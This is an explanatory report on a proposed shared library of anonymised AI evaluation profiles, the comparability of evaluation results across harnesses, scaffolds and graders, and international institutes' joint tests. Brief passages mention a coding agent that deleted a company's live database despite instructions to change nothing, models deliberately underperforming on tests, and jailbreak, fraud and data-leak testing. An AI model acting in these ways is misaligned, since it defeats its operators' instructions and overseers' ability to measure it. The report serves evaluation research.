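# Shared libraries of anonymised AI evaluation profiles and their use in checking unusual results

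## What would a precedent library of AI evaluation profiles be?

A precedent library is a proposed shared store of past AI test results. Each entry would be an evaluation profile, a structured record of one AI system's scores on several tests and the conditions of testing. The library would leave out the names of the system and its developer. Someone with a puzzling result could look up how comparable systems had scored and judge whether the new result fits. As of December 2026, nobody appears to run such a library.

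An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. The evaluator may be the developer, a government institute, an auditor or an independent researcher. The simplest evaluations use a list of questions with known answers and a harness, the software that gives the questions to the model, collects the replies and scores them. Agents, which take actions such as sending email or editing files, need a more elaborate test. The model works through a scaffold (the tools, prompts and control code that let it act), and the evaluator looks at the whole chain of actions as well as the outcome.

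Either way, the test produces a number, which is hard to interpret by itself. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. People usually want to know how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, and the 95% confidence interval for that runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better.

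Test conditions can move a score further than that. Singapore's result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after testers fixed differences in how answers were read and in length limits, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Elicitation also matters, because an evaluator who allows more attempts, better tools or more computing power will often get better performance from the same model.

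The significance of a result also depends on what other systems score. If nearly every model gets 95% on a test, we learn little about a new model when it also gets 95%. ISED considers information on how a result clusters with other models' results, or diverges from them, "crucial for understanding the significance of the results". A precedent library would supply that information if its records were good enough to compare.

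A library that copied its entries from published evaluation reports would have gaps, because many reports leave out context about the evaluation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems from 0 to 2 on nine elements of context. The grades reflected only whether a report gave the information, not how well the evaluators had done the work. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and badly on what access and resources they had (0.35). They scored lowest on how the auditors were chosen and paid (0.15).

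### What a profile looks like

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, published a detailed format in September 2026. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) sorts test results into eight dimensions and converts each result to a band: 0 (unacceptable), 1 (below expectations), 2 (adequate), 3 (good) or 4 (excellent). The table applies this format to an invented office agent that manages email and calendars. It has one measure per dimension for simplicity, but a real profile could have several.

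| Dimension | What it covers | Invented result | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Performance on core tasks | Completes 72% of tasks | 3 |
| Robustness | Consistency under repetition and disturbance | Recovers from 55% of errors | 2 |
| Safety | Harmful outputs or actions, resistance to attack | 8% of actions break a safety rule | 3 |
| Fairness | Unequal performance or harm across groups | Small gap between user groups | 3 |
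| Transparency | Documentation, explanations, reliability of stated confidence | No usable measure of confidence | N/A |
| Governance | Whether outsiders can check the system and its records | Most recorded runs reproducible | 3 |
| Oversight | Whether people can intervene and stop the system | Asks before 76% of high-impact actions | 1 |
| Efficiency | Computing, time, energy and money | Costs 60% of the agreed budget | 2 |

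For most measures where higher is better, each band covers a fifth of the scale, so 72% falls in band 3. The bands for rates of bad behaviour are stricter. A system needs a rate below 5% for band 4, and a rate of 40% or more puts it in band 0.

Every score also has an uncertainty interval. The evaluator draws many random resamples from the test items, recalculates the average each time and reports the range in which most of the averages fall, a method called the bootstrap. If the office agent's 72% came from 100 tasks, the 95% interval would run from about 63% to 81%, just reaching band 4. "N/A" means that no suitable measure was available, which distinguishes a missing test from a failed one.

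The Oversight rate in the table, 76%, would normally earn band 3, but an agent that seeks confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact or irreversible actions can get no more than band 1 for the whole dimension. Raza and colleagues set two more overrides. If 20% or more of an agent's actions are unsafe, Safety drops to band 0 and the evaluator marks the system as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions. If contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, is 40% or more, the evaluator discards the score on that test. The format has no overall total by default, because a strong capability score could hide a weak safety score. Evaluators who want a total must declare their weights before scoring.

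Bands make a profile easy to read, but they are too coarse for finding unusual results. Completion rates of 61% and 79% both fall in band 3. For some measures, such as win rates against other models, the band depends on the system's rank in the current pool, so an unchanged system could drop from band 4 to band 2 as stronger ones join. A library would therefore have to keep the original scores. The Vector format provides for this by including an evidence package with each profile, which holds the original scores, the settings, the contamination checks and the version of the pool.

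The format is a careful way to record results, but it is not yet known whether the bands mean much outside the test. The thresholds are defaults, and several of the measures are not yet in operation. Raza and colleagues call empirical validation "an essential next step" and want future work on how profiles relate to what happens after deployment.

### One profile's route through the library

Suppose a government institute has tested the office agent and wants to contribute the result. The sketch below shows how a library could work, and all its numbers are invented.

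The institute submits the profile and its evidence package. A reviewer who took no part in the test checks that the record is complete, that the bands follow from the scores and that the settings would allow someone else to repeat the work. The record then goes to the custodian, the body that holds the library and decides who may add, read and correct records. The custodian removes the developer's name, the model's name and version, and any other detail that would obviously identify them. A reader might still work out which system the profile describes from a distinctive set of scores, which is called re-identification. The custodian would probably also keep a private key that links each record to its source, since someone may later need to ask questions about it.

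The library stores the profile with others, and users can search them by type of system, test version, harness, scaffold and elicitation. Once stored, the profile is a precedent, meaning an earlier profile available for comparison.

Eight months later, an institute in another country tests a different office agent. The agent completes 74% of its tasks, which is ordinary, but only 1% of its actions break a safety rule. The institute asks the library for a reference group, the set of earlier profiles similar enough to compare, and gets profiles of thirty agents of about the same ability, tested in about the same way. Their rule-breaking rates run from 5% to 14%, with the first agent at 8%. The custodian flags the new result because it looks like an outlier, further from its reference group than ordinary variation would explain.

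The institute then re-validates the result by reading the logs, scoring them again and repeating the test. It may find that the logging software missed every action the agent took through its calendar tool, and that the corrected rate is 9%. Or the result may hold because the developer has found a better way to train agents to follow rules. In that case, the institute adds the 1% rate to the library with a note of the checks, and the next unusually safe agent will look slightly less unusual. The institute can't distinguish the two cases from the flag alone, so it uses the flag only to decide which results to check.

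The Vector Institute paper by Raza and colleagues describes a partial version of this route. Profiles enter a "reference pool" after independent review, with repeat tests on a sample of submissions. The paper describes no step that removes names.

### Three uses

The most obvious use is comparison across countries. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and in July 2026 they completed their first joint guidance on good practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the guidance covers how to keep both the way answers are generated and the way they are scored comparable. Such guidance can make evaluators work more alike, and a store of their results would let them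 check whether it had by measuring the between-evaluator spread, which is the variation that appears when different evaluators run the same test on the same system.

Existing AI governance provisions give some reason to want such a library. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Few of these provisions are binding, and the party being tested most often does the testing itself, which makes an outside point of comparison more valuable. However, *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI tools for legal work, cautions that measurements from one jurisdiction or language are generally not comparable with those from another, so every profile would have to record its jurisdiction and language.

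A second use is checking whether verdicts are consistent. A verdict is a decision based on scores, such as permission to release a system. Suppose that two regulators see near-identical profiles, both with Oversight at band 1, and one approves the agent while the other refuses. With a library, each could discover the disagreement. It might be justified if one agent was to sort newsletters and the other to handle hospital appointments. The right weights for the scores also depend on the intended use, which is why Raza and colleagues decline to set default weights. A library meant to check consistency would therefore need fields for the decision, the intended use and the reasons, in addition to the scores in the Vector format.

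The last use is to flag unusual results for re-validation. An evaluator could do this with its own archive, but most archives are small, and an evaluator's habitual mistakes will look normal among its own results. Companies probably hold much of the best comparison material. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build AI safety benchmarks, found that industry participants rely heavily on internal evaluations and that companies rarely share these or open them to outside scrutiny. Anonymity is partly meant to change that, since a developer might contribute an embarrassing result if nobody could trace it, but no one has tested this on a library of this kind.

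### Why "precedent", and what the library is not

In a precedent library, an earlier profile informs a later judgement but does not bind it. This is a weaker sense of precedent than the usual one in common-law countries such as England and the United States, where a court must generally follow the rulings of higher courts on the same point of law. It is closer to what lawyers call persuasive precedent, such as a foreign ruling that a judge may consider and then decline to follow. The weaker sense is useful because earlier profiles may share an error. If all thirty profiles in the office agent's reference group came from a harness with the same bug, a duty to follow them would force evaluators to treat the bug's effects as correct.

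Several existing kinds of collection resemble the proposed library from a distance.

| Collection | What one entry describes | Names | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | A model's score on a test | Shown | Which model scores highest? |
| Incident database | A reported failure or demonstrated weakness | Usually shown | What has gone wrong? |
| Public AI register | An AI system in government | Usually shown | Where does government use AI? |
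| Precedent library (proposed) | One system's results on several tests, with conditions | Removed | Is this result unusual for such a system? |

A leaderboard needs names because its purpose is to rank. Broader collections also need them, such as Every Eval Ever, a public database with more than 22,000 model results according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. A precedent library could do without a ranking, because an evaluator checking whether 1% is a plausible rate of unsafe actions doesn't need to know who ranked first.

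Incident databases record events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public disclosures about AI agents, including a report that a coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Such reports show that a failure can happen but not how often, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Kumar and colleagues therefore rule out using the registry to calculate failure rates.

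The share of their records that involved real harm, 38%, mostly reflects where the records came from. Harm occurred in 179 of 202 attacks and accidents in actual use, but in only 5 of 285 research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed weaknesses. A precedent library would misrepresent normal results in a similar way if evaluators mainly submitted their surprising ones.

Public registers list the AI systems that government bodies use or plan to use. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The registers rarely included questions about external evaluation, so most could not serve as a source of test results. Registers with the longest forms often had many blank fields, which suggests that a library would need to enforce its required fields as well as list them.

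### The nearest proposals

The closest thing to such a library now being built comes from Luxembourg. The EU's AI Act obliges each member state to set up, by August 2027, at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before release. In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) present open-source software that converts results from different testing tools into a common format and stores them together. They read Article 58(2)(i) of the Act, which has the EU's AI Office collect aggregated findings from the sandboxes, as presupposing results that are comparable in this way. They have tried the formatting and reporting parts in one live sandbox project. Aggregating findings across Europe is a different task from checking one new result against earlier anonymised ones, but it would need much of the same infrastructure.

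The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for a US federal body that would accredit AI auditors, fund them through an opt-in industry fee and assign them to audits, so that developers no longer choose who examines them. Its four recommendations do not include a library of past profiles. If Congress created such a body, results from its assigned auditors could go into one.

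## What do existing collections of AI evaluation results hold, and are their entries comparable?

Existing collections hold many scores but little information about how evaluators obtained them, so comparing one entry with another is rarely safe. These collections are still the best guide to what a precedent library's entries would look like.

The broadest collection is Every Eval Ever, a public database run by the EvalEval Coalition, a community of AI researchers. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report that the database covers 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks (standard tests) and 31 reporting formats. By early May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results. About 71% came through alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and 12% from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

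The total probably counts some models more than once. For example, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" are separate entries among the 25 models with the most results. The newest model among those 25 is GPT-5, from August 2025. A library that started from this database would have many precedents for older models but few for those that evaluators are testing now.

### What one record contains

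All records in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* follow the same schema, or fixed layout. Each record describes one evaluation run and has up to five blocks of information. For example, one record describes a test of xAI's model Grok 2 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants.

The source block names Arcadia Impact as the evaluator and classes it as a third party, meaning that it didn't develop the model. The block also shows that the result came from a test run. Most records in the database have the other label, "documentation", because a contributor copied the score from a paper or a leaderboard.

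The model block gives the exact version, grok-2-1212. It also has fields for the inference platform, which is the online service some evaluators use to reach the model, and the inference engine, which is the software others use to run it on their own machines. The schema includes these fields because the same model can give different answers through different services.

The configuration block is for the settings used to generate the answers, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the maximum length of a reply. Contributors who don't know a setting leave it visibly absent instead of filling in a likely default.

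The results block holds the score, 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the information needed to interpret it. Higher is better on GAIA, but a score of 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic language and poor on many coding tests. The block can also hold standard errors and confidence intervals.

The last block is an optional companion file with one entry per test item. Each entry contains the prompt, the model's reply, the correct answer and the score. For an agent, the file can hold the whole exchange, including every tool call.

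A separate required field records the harness, in this case version 0.3.87 of Inspect AI. Each run also gets its own random identifier. The designers chose not to merge records with the same model, test and settings, because that would have required knowing every setting that matters. The collection therefore keeps contradictory results, and analysts decide later which records are duplicates. Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record, even to correct it.

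### How results enter the database

The project supplies converters, programs that read a harness's own files and fill in the schema, because few evaluators would retype their results into a new layout. The main converters cover three widely used harnesses: HELM from Stanford University, lm-eval-harness from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect AI from UK AISI. Contributors have added converters for public leaderboards.

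A record made from a harness log can be much more detailed than one made from a paper. The Inspect AI converter can recover the prompt template, the agent's tools, the limits on its work and the setup of the sandbox (the isolated environment in which it acted). It can also replace a general model name with a dated version. Papers rarely include all of these details.

Software checks that each submission has the required fields, that the fields contain the right kind of data and that any companion files exist. It also warns of likely duplicates. A wrong score in the right format will still pass these checks, and Batzner and colleagues expect some errors and inconsistencies to remain.

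Conversion can add errors. If an item in an lm-eval-harness log has no numerical score, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer as incorrect. Someone reading the item-level file could mistake an ungraded answer for a failed one unless they checked the original scoring data, which the converter also keeps. A precedent library would need to distinguish ungraded answers from failed ones, as Raza and colleagues' profile format does with its "N/A" entries.

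### What the records leave out

Every record names a model, and nearly all link to the source of the benchmark. Far fewer give details of the test conditions. The percentages in the table are averages over the 31 formats, with each format counting equally.

| Detail | Present | What a reader can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the metric | 77% | Whether two scores measure the same quantity |
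| Number of samples behind the score | 30% | Whether a difference could be due to chance |
| Inference platform | 27% | Whether a difference comes from the model or from the service running it |
| Temperature | 23% | How much the score might change if someone repeated the test |
| Maximum length of reply | 23% | Whether a low score reflects answers that the harness cut short |
| Number of model parameters | 3% | Whether two models are of similar size |

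Counting formats equally makes the database look better documented than it is, because a small leaderboard with good records affects the average as much as the huge collection of results from papers. The inference platform is missing or unknown for more than 98% of individual results.

The Grok 2 record shows why the number of samples matters. Its score is exactly 1/26, which could mean one success in 26 tasks or ten in 260. With 26 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would reach almost 20%, so a second model that scored 15% might be no better. With 260, the interval would stop at about 7%, and the second model would almost certainly be better.

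The other gaps are harder to correct by calculation. Length limits were part of the problem with Singapore's first mathematics result, and testers could discover this only because they had access to the test setup. Someone who sees a low score in Every Eval Ever usually doesn't have that access.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in the database would cost between $221,000 and $368,000 at the prices of mid-range and expensive models. They assume short questions and leave out the cost of agents, repeated runs and failed attempts, so the real figure would be much higher. Some older commercial models are also no longer available to test.

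### When the same label covers different measurements

In 2023, LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, had two quite different scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It scored 63.7 with the evaluation harness HELM and 48.8 with another, lm-eval-harness, a gap of almost 15 points under the same model and test names. Harnesses can differ in how they word questions and extract answers. For instance, one may use the text the model writes, while another takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

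Suppose a precedent library held fifty MMLU results from HELM and received a new one from lm-eval-harness. If the records didn't name the harness, the new model would look much weaker than its peers, and the custodian might flag it as an outlier. A model that was really 15 points better than its peers could also look ordinary.

Every Eval Ever keeps both LLaMA results, 48.8 and 63.7, each with the name of its harness. Readers can easily see the conflict, but the scores aren't comparable because no formula converts scores from one harness to the other. To compare them, an evaluator would have to rescore the original outputs or run the test again.

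Sometimes a conversion does exist. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. The evaluator adds up the model's prediction losses over the whole text, divides the total by the number of units in the text, and raises *e* to the result:

perplexity = *e*^(total loss ÷ number of units)

Results based on a model's loss may be reported per word or per token, a piece of text that can be shorter than a word. Batzner and colleagues report both versions for two models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model's total loss is the same in both versions.

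| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Llama 2 leads OPT on perplexity by 5.4 per token and 3.5 per word. If one evaluator reported OPT per token and another reported Llama 2 per word, both under the heading "perplexity", Llama 2's lead would appear to be only 2.1. With the units swapped, it would appear to be 6.8.

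A record that included the numbers of tokens and words would let a reader convert between per-token and per-word figures. The figures here imply that Llama 2's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, produced about 1.28 tokens per word, since 5.47 to the power of 1.28 is about 8.8. Different models also split text into tokens differently, so even per-token figures may not be comparable with each other. Per-word figures avoid that problem if both evaluators count words the same way.

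For agents, the scaffold can matter even more than the harness. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on it with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1%, compared with 42.2% with Claude Code. Because the scaffold's effect depends on the model, a library couldn't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

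Results with the same accuracy can also differ in cost. On CocoaBench, another test for agents, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with each of two scaffolds, but one cost an average of $0.70 per task and the other $1.00. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that it is difficult to compare any two evaluation scores because so many settings can alter a result.

### Software that warns about weak comparisons

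Most readers won't check every setting before they compare two scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), another EvalEval project, does some of this checking for them. It combines results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and information about the models. The collection has 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

The software first matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then gives each result a precise place in a hierarchy of tests. For example, it places a GPT-5 score of 0.994 reported for "MATH" under accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, within a set of results from the company Artificial Analysis. It would place a score on a different part of MATH elsewhere and would not treat the two as competing results.

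Four signals then indicate possible problems. Two cover documentation, showing whether the record has enough settings to repeat the test and how much of the wider description of the benchmark is available. The provenance signal shows who reported the result, whether that party developed the model, and whether anyone else has reported on the same combination. It depends on evaluators describing their relationship to the developer honestly.

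The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* website has a comparability signal, which applies when there are at least two reports for the same model, benchmark and metric. If the scores differ by more than 5%, the software flags them and lists the settings that differ, such as the temperature or the number of worked examples in the prompt. The website shows each result and doesn't choose between them.

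The 5% threshold is crude because it is the same for every test and ignores chance variation. Suppose a model can answer 83% of questions of one kind, and two evaluators each test it on a separate random set of 100. If the threshold means five percentage points, the software would flag their results about 30% of the time, even if both evaluators did everything correctly. With 10,000 questions each, a four-point gap would be strong evidence that the test conditions differed, but the software would not flag it. A precedent library would need a threshold that accounts for the number of questions.

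Reuel and colleagues also used the software to measure how complete public reporting is. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric they examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, those settings were only the temperature and the maximum reply length. For agents, they also included the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work, and no record had either.

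Developers documented their own tests less thoroughly than outside evaluators did. Across the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both, the outside evaluators' reports included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' reports included none.

The scarcity of repeated tests is an even bigger obstacle for a precedent library. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Just 181 groups of results had scores from several organisations on the same metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the threshold. These groups are too few, and not a random sample, so they can't show how often evaluators disagree in general. A library would need to know how much scores vary between evaluators to judge whether a result was unusual, and public data are too thin to give a reliable figure.

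### Results for individual test items

Evaluators could resolve some of these disagreements if they shared each agent's answers as well as its total score. Two agents that each complete 72% of their tasks may fail on completely different ones, and their totals would not show this. With the individual answers, an evaluator can compare the agents only on tasks that both attempted, or apply a new scoring rule to old answers.

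OpenEval is an archive built around item-level results. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, criticises the preprint introducing OpenEval for not crediting earlier researchers who called for item-level reporting. The newsletter still supports the goal, and considers the main challenge in 2026 to be organising the results of costly and complex agent tests so that others can reuse them.

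Item-level data can also help reveal problems that a total score would hide. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used answers from 192 models to show that patterns across items can expose simple forms of deliberate underperformance, and can also expose when a provider has replaced one model with another behind the same online service.

UK AISI, a government institute, is working with the EvalEval Coalition to make benchmark results reproducible (Ghosh, 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*). The institute also develops the evaluation harness Inspect AI, so it can influence the quality of records at an early stage. A harness can save the settings automatically while a test is running, which is far more reliable than asking a contributor to find them in a paper a year later.

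### A common format for European test results

Every Eval Ever is mainly suited to tests of single text-based language models. European regulators will need to store a wider range of evidence, including manual checks. The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator, the Luxembourg software for regulatory sandboxes, has a shared data model for this purpose. It extends the Structured Metrics Metamodel, an industry standard for recording measurements, with information about the AI system, the data, the test settings and the relevant legal requirements. A result from a fairness test and an answer on a governance checklist can then go into the same database and report.

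Buscemi and colleagues checked the model with ten testing tools, which covered the safety and robustness of language models and the performance of conventional machine learning. They confirmed that each tool's output fitted the model without losing information, that they could retrieve and combine the records, and that the software could display them without special code for each tool. It is still unknown whether the model would suit more specialised systems.

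The live pilot was narrower, testing a chatbot that an Italian start-up had built to help organisations assess the privacy risks of handling personal data in English, French and Italian. Testers used an existing benchmark to measure the chatbot's resistance to malicious prompts and a new test to measure how well it completed its assessments. In the first round, a significant share of the malicious prompts succeeded. Results improved in a second round, after the developers added safeguards. The resulting report became an appendix to the project's official record.

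The pilot showed that the data model could hold results from two quite different tests without being changed. The testers ran both tests outside the Configurator and imported the results, so they did not try its system for running tests. They also did not use its questionnaire for describing the AI system or produce any tamper-evident logs. The pilot covered only one chatbot, so it could not show whether results from different companies or countries would be comparable. Buscemi and colleagues describe pooling European findings as a future possibility.

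The untested questionnaire matters for a precedent library because system descriptions would determine which profiles belong in a reference group. The Configurator uses a language model to turn the questionnaire answers into a standard description. In internal use, it sometimes assigned a system to the wrong sector or gave inconsistent amounts of detail for similar answers. Users can correct the descriptions by hand, but nobody has measured how often they are wrong. A hospital scheduling agent labelled "retail" would go into the wrong reference group even if all its scores were accurate.

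A developer that influences which tests are chosen can leave out those its system would probably fail. The Configurator keeps a list of the selected tests with the results, so a regulator can see what is missing. A library would need the same list, since a profile with five good scores means less if the developer chose those five tests from a set of twenty.

### The minimum record

There is no official standard for what a precedent record must contain. The fields in the table are a proposed minimum, based on the failures above. They would apply to each result in a profile, although a profile with several results from the same run could store the shared details once.

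| Field | Why a precedent needs it |
|---|---|
| Identifier for the run, with links to any repeats | Keeps conflicting results separate and stops users from counting one run twice |
| Type of system and a broad measure of its size or ability | Lets users find similar systems without knowing their names |
| Exact model version, in the custodian's private key | Shows whether two results concern the same system |
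| Inference platform or engine, with its version | Separates a change in the model from a change in the service |
| Test name, version and part | Prevents comparisons between different sets of questions |
| Harness, its version and the prompt template | Accounts for gaps like the one between LLaMA's two MMLU scores |
| Scaffold, tools and limits on time or spending | Accounts for gaps like the one between Opus 4.5's two CORE-Bench scores |
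| Temperature, maximum reply length and number of attempts | Shows how much randomness to expect and how much effort went into elicitation |
| Definition of the metric, including its units and any AI model that graded the answers | Prevents errors like the mixing of perplexity per token and per word |
| Original score, number of items and number of runs | Lets users calculate how much of a difference could be due to chance |
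| Evaluator's relationship to the developer | Lets users check whether developers' own results are systematically higher |
| Source of the record: a harness log or a published report | Shows how far anyone can check the details |
| Date of the test | Lets users allow for progress in AI and for changes to online services |
| Contamination check and its result | Warns that a high score may come from memorised answers |
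| List of all the tests selected, including unfinished ones | Makes it harder to submit only the favourable results |
| Item-level results, or where the evaluator keeps them | Makes it possible to rescore an unusual result and find its cause |

The fields for verdicts, jurisdiction and language, mentioned earlier, would come on top of these.

A library that required every field would have to reject almost all existing public results. Every Eval Ever requires very little, which is how it grew so large. A reasonable compromise would be to accept older records with some fields marked "unknown" but keep them out of any reference group where the missing detail could change the answer. For example, an MMLU score with no recorded harness could still help someone trace a model's history, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a new MMLU score is an outlier. For new tests, the custodian could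 require the full record, since the harness can save most of the technical fields automatically.

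## Can evaluators in different countries compare and share their results?

Evaluators in different countries can get comparable results if they agree on the details of a test and check each other's logs. Government institutes have done this on a small scale. Sharing the results is harder, because contracts, confidentiality law and national security limit what an institute may pass on.

Most of the evidence comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its founding *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore,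 the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

### One model, three institutes

In the Network's first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows the percentage scores that the Singapore AI Safety Institute published.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
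| GSM8K, before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 6.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 9.4 |

The initial gap in scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, was unintended. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US even used the same examples. Singapore's score rose after testers fixed the answer-reading and length-limit problems mentioned earlier, which they had found by sharing their code and going through the logs together.

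A gap of 1.6 points remained between the UK and the US. The UK reported an uncertainty of ±0.6 and the US ±0.5, which are the standard errors expected if each institute used all 1,319 questions in the standard test set. If the institutes had used separate samples of questions, a gap of that size would be borderline statistically significant. But if both used the same questions, the choice of questions can't explain the gap. It probably comes from randomness in the model's answers or a remaining difference in the set-up.

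The gap in scores on SQuAD2.0 came mostly from deliberate differences in prompting. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to check whether the model makes something up. The UK gave basic instructions with no worked examples, while Singapore added four examples. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its detailed instructions. The UK's score measures what the model does with a simple prompt and the US score measures what it can do with more elicitation, so none of the scores is wrong. A precedent library would have to put them in different reference groups.

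These gaps are a first indication of how much results vary between evaluators, but they come from one model and three institutes. The institutes also acknowledged that both tests were probably too easy to separate strong models. When scores are close to 100%, they can't differ much between evaluators, so a harder test could show larger gaps. Only the US ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages, so there were no other evaluators' results to compare.

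### Ten languages and many graders

The second exercise, which ran until February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

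Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, to see whether a slightly different computing environment changed the results. Staff at the institutes then graded the responses in the languages they knew. On average, human graders found 85.1% of Model A's responses acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't reveal which is A and which is B, so governments have already published anonymised results on a very small scale.

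An AI judge graded the same responses and disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, they disagreed because the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful content anyway, and the judge had treated the warning as enough.

Japan's detailed figures show how much the choice of grader can matter. They cover 400 Japanese responses from each model.

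| Grader | Acceptable, first model | Acceptable, second model | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.8% | 92.5% | 12.8 points |
| AI judge | 89.8% | 97.3% | 7.5 points |

If one institute used human graders and another used the AI judge, their scores for the first model would differ by ten points, even with identical responses. As with scaffolds, no fixed correction would work, because the judge's leniency raised the first model's score by ten points and the other's by about five.

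Human graders disagreed too. A French grader thought a response about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while an English grader thought a very similar response was not. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and reviewers sometimes reversed their own earlier judgements. Detailed guides and long discussions of the criteria did not remove this subjectivity, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. But in more than 80% of the cases where the English and translated prompts received different verdicts, the model had given genuinely different responses, so grader subjectivity was not the main cause of differences between languages.

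### Tests of agents

The Network published its third exercise, on agents, at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). One part, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed models, one large and closed, the other smaller and open, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. To pass, an agent had to refuse malicious requests and complete harmless ones safely. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%.

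Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. One AI judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The human graders also had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. When a task ended in a technical failure, some graders still chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked it "N/A".

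The report's Canadian chapter gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, but its French chapter gives it as 60%. The figures may differ because one team counted the "N/A" tasks in the total and the other left them out. A library would need to set one rule for counting these tasks and record the number of "N/A" results.

The tasks also changed a little in translation. For example, the Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service used in Kenya, with Airtel Money. This makes a task more realistic for Hindi speakers but less like the original.

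The Farsi results show why evaluators should report a capability score alongside a safety score. On tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that this was because the model was worse at using its tools in Farsi, and so less able to follow malicious instructions, rather than because it was more careful. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A regulator in a Farsi-speaking country who saw only the safety score might conclude that the model was more careful in Farsi.

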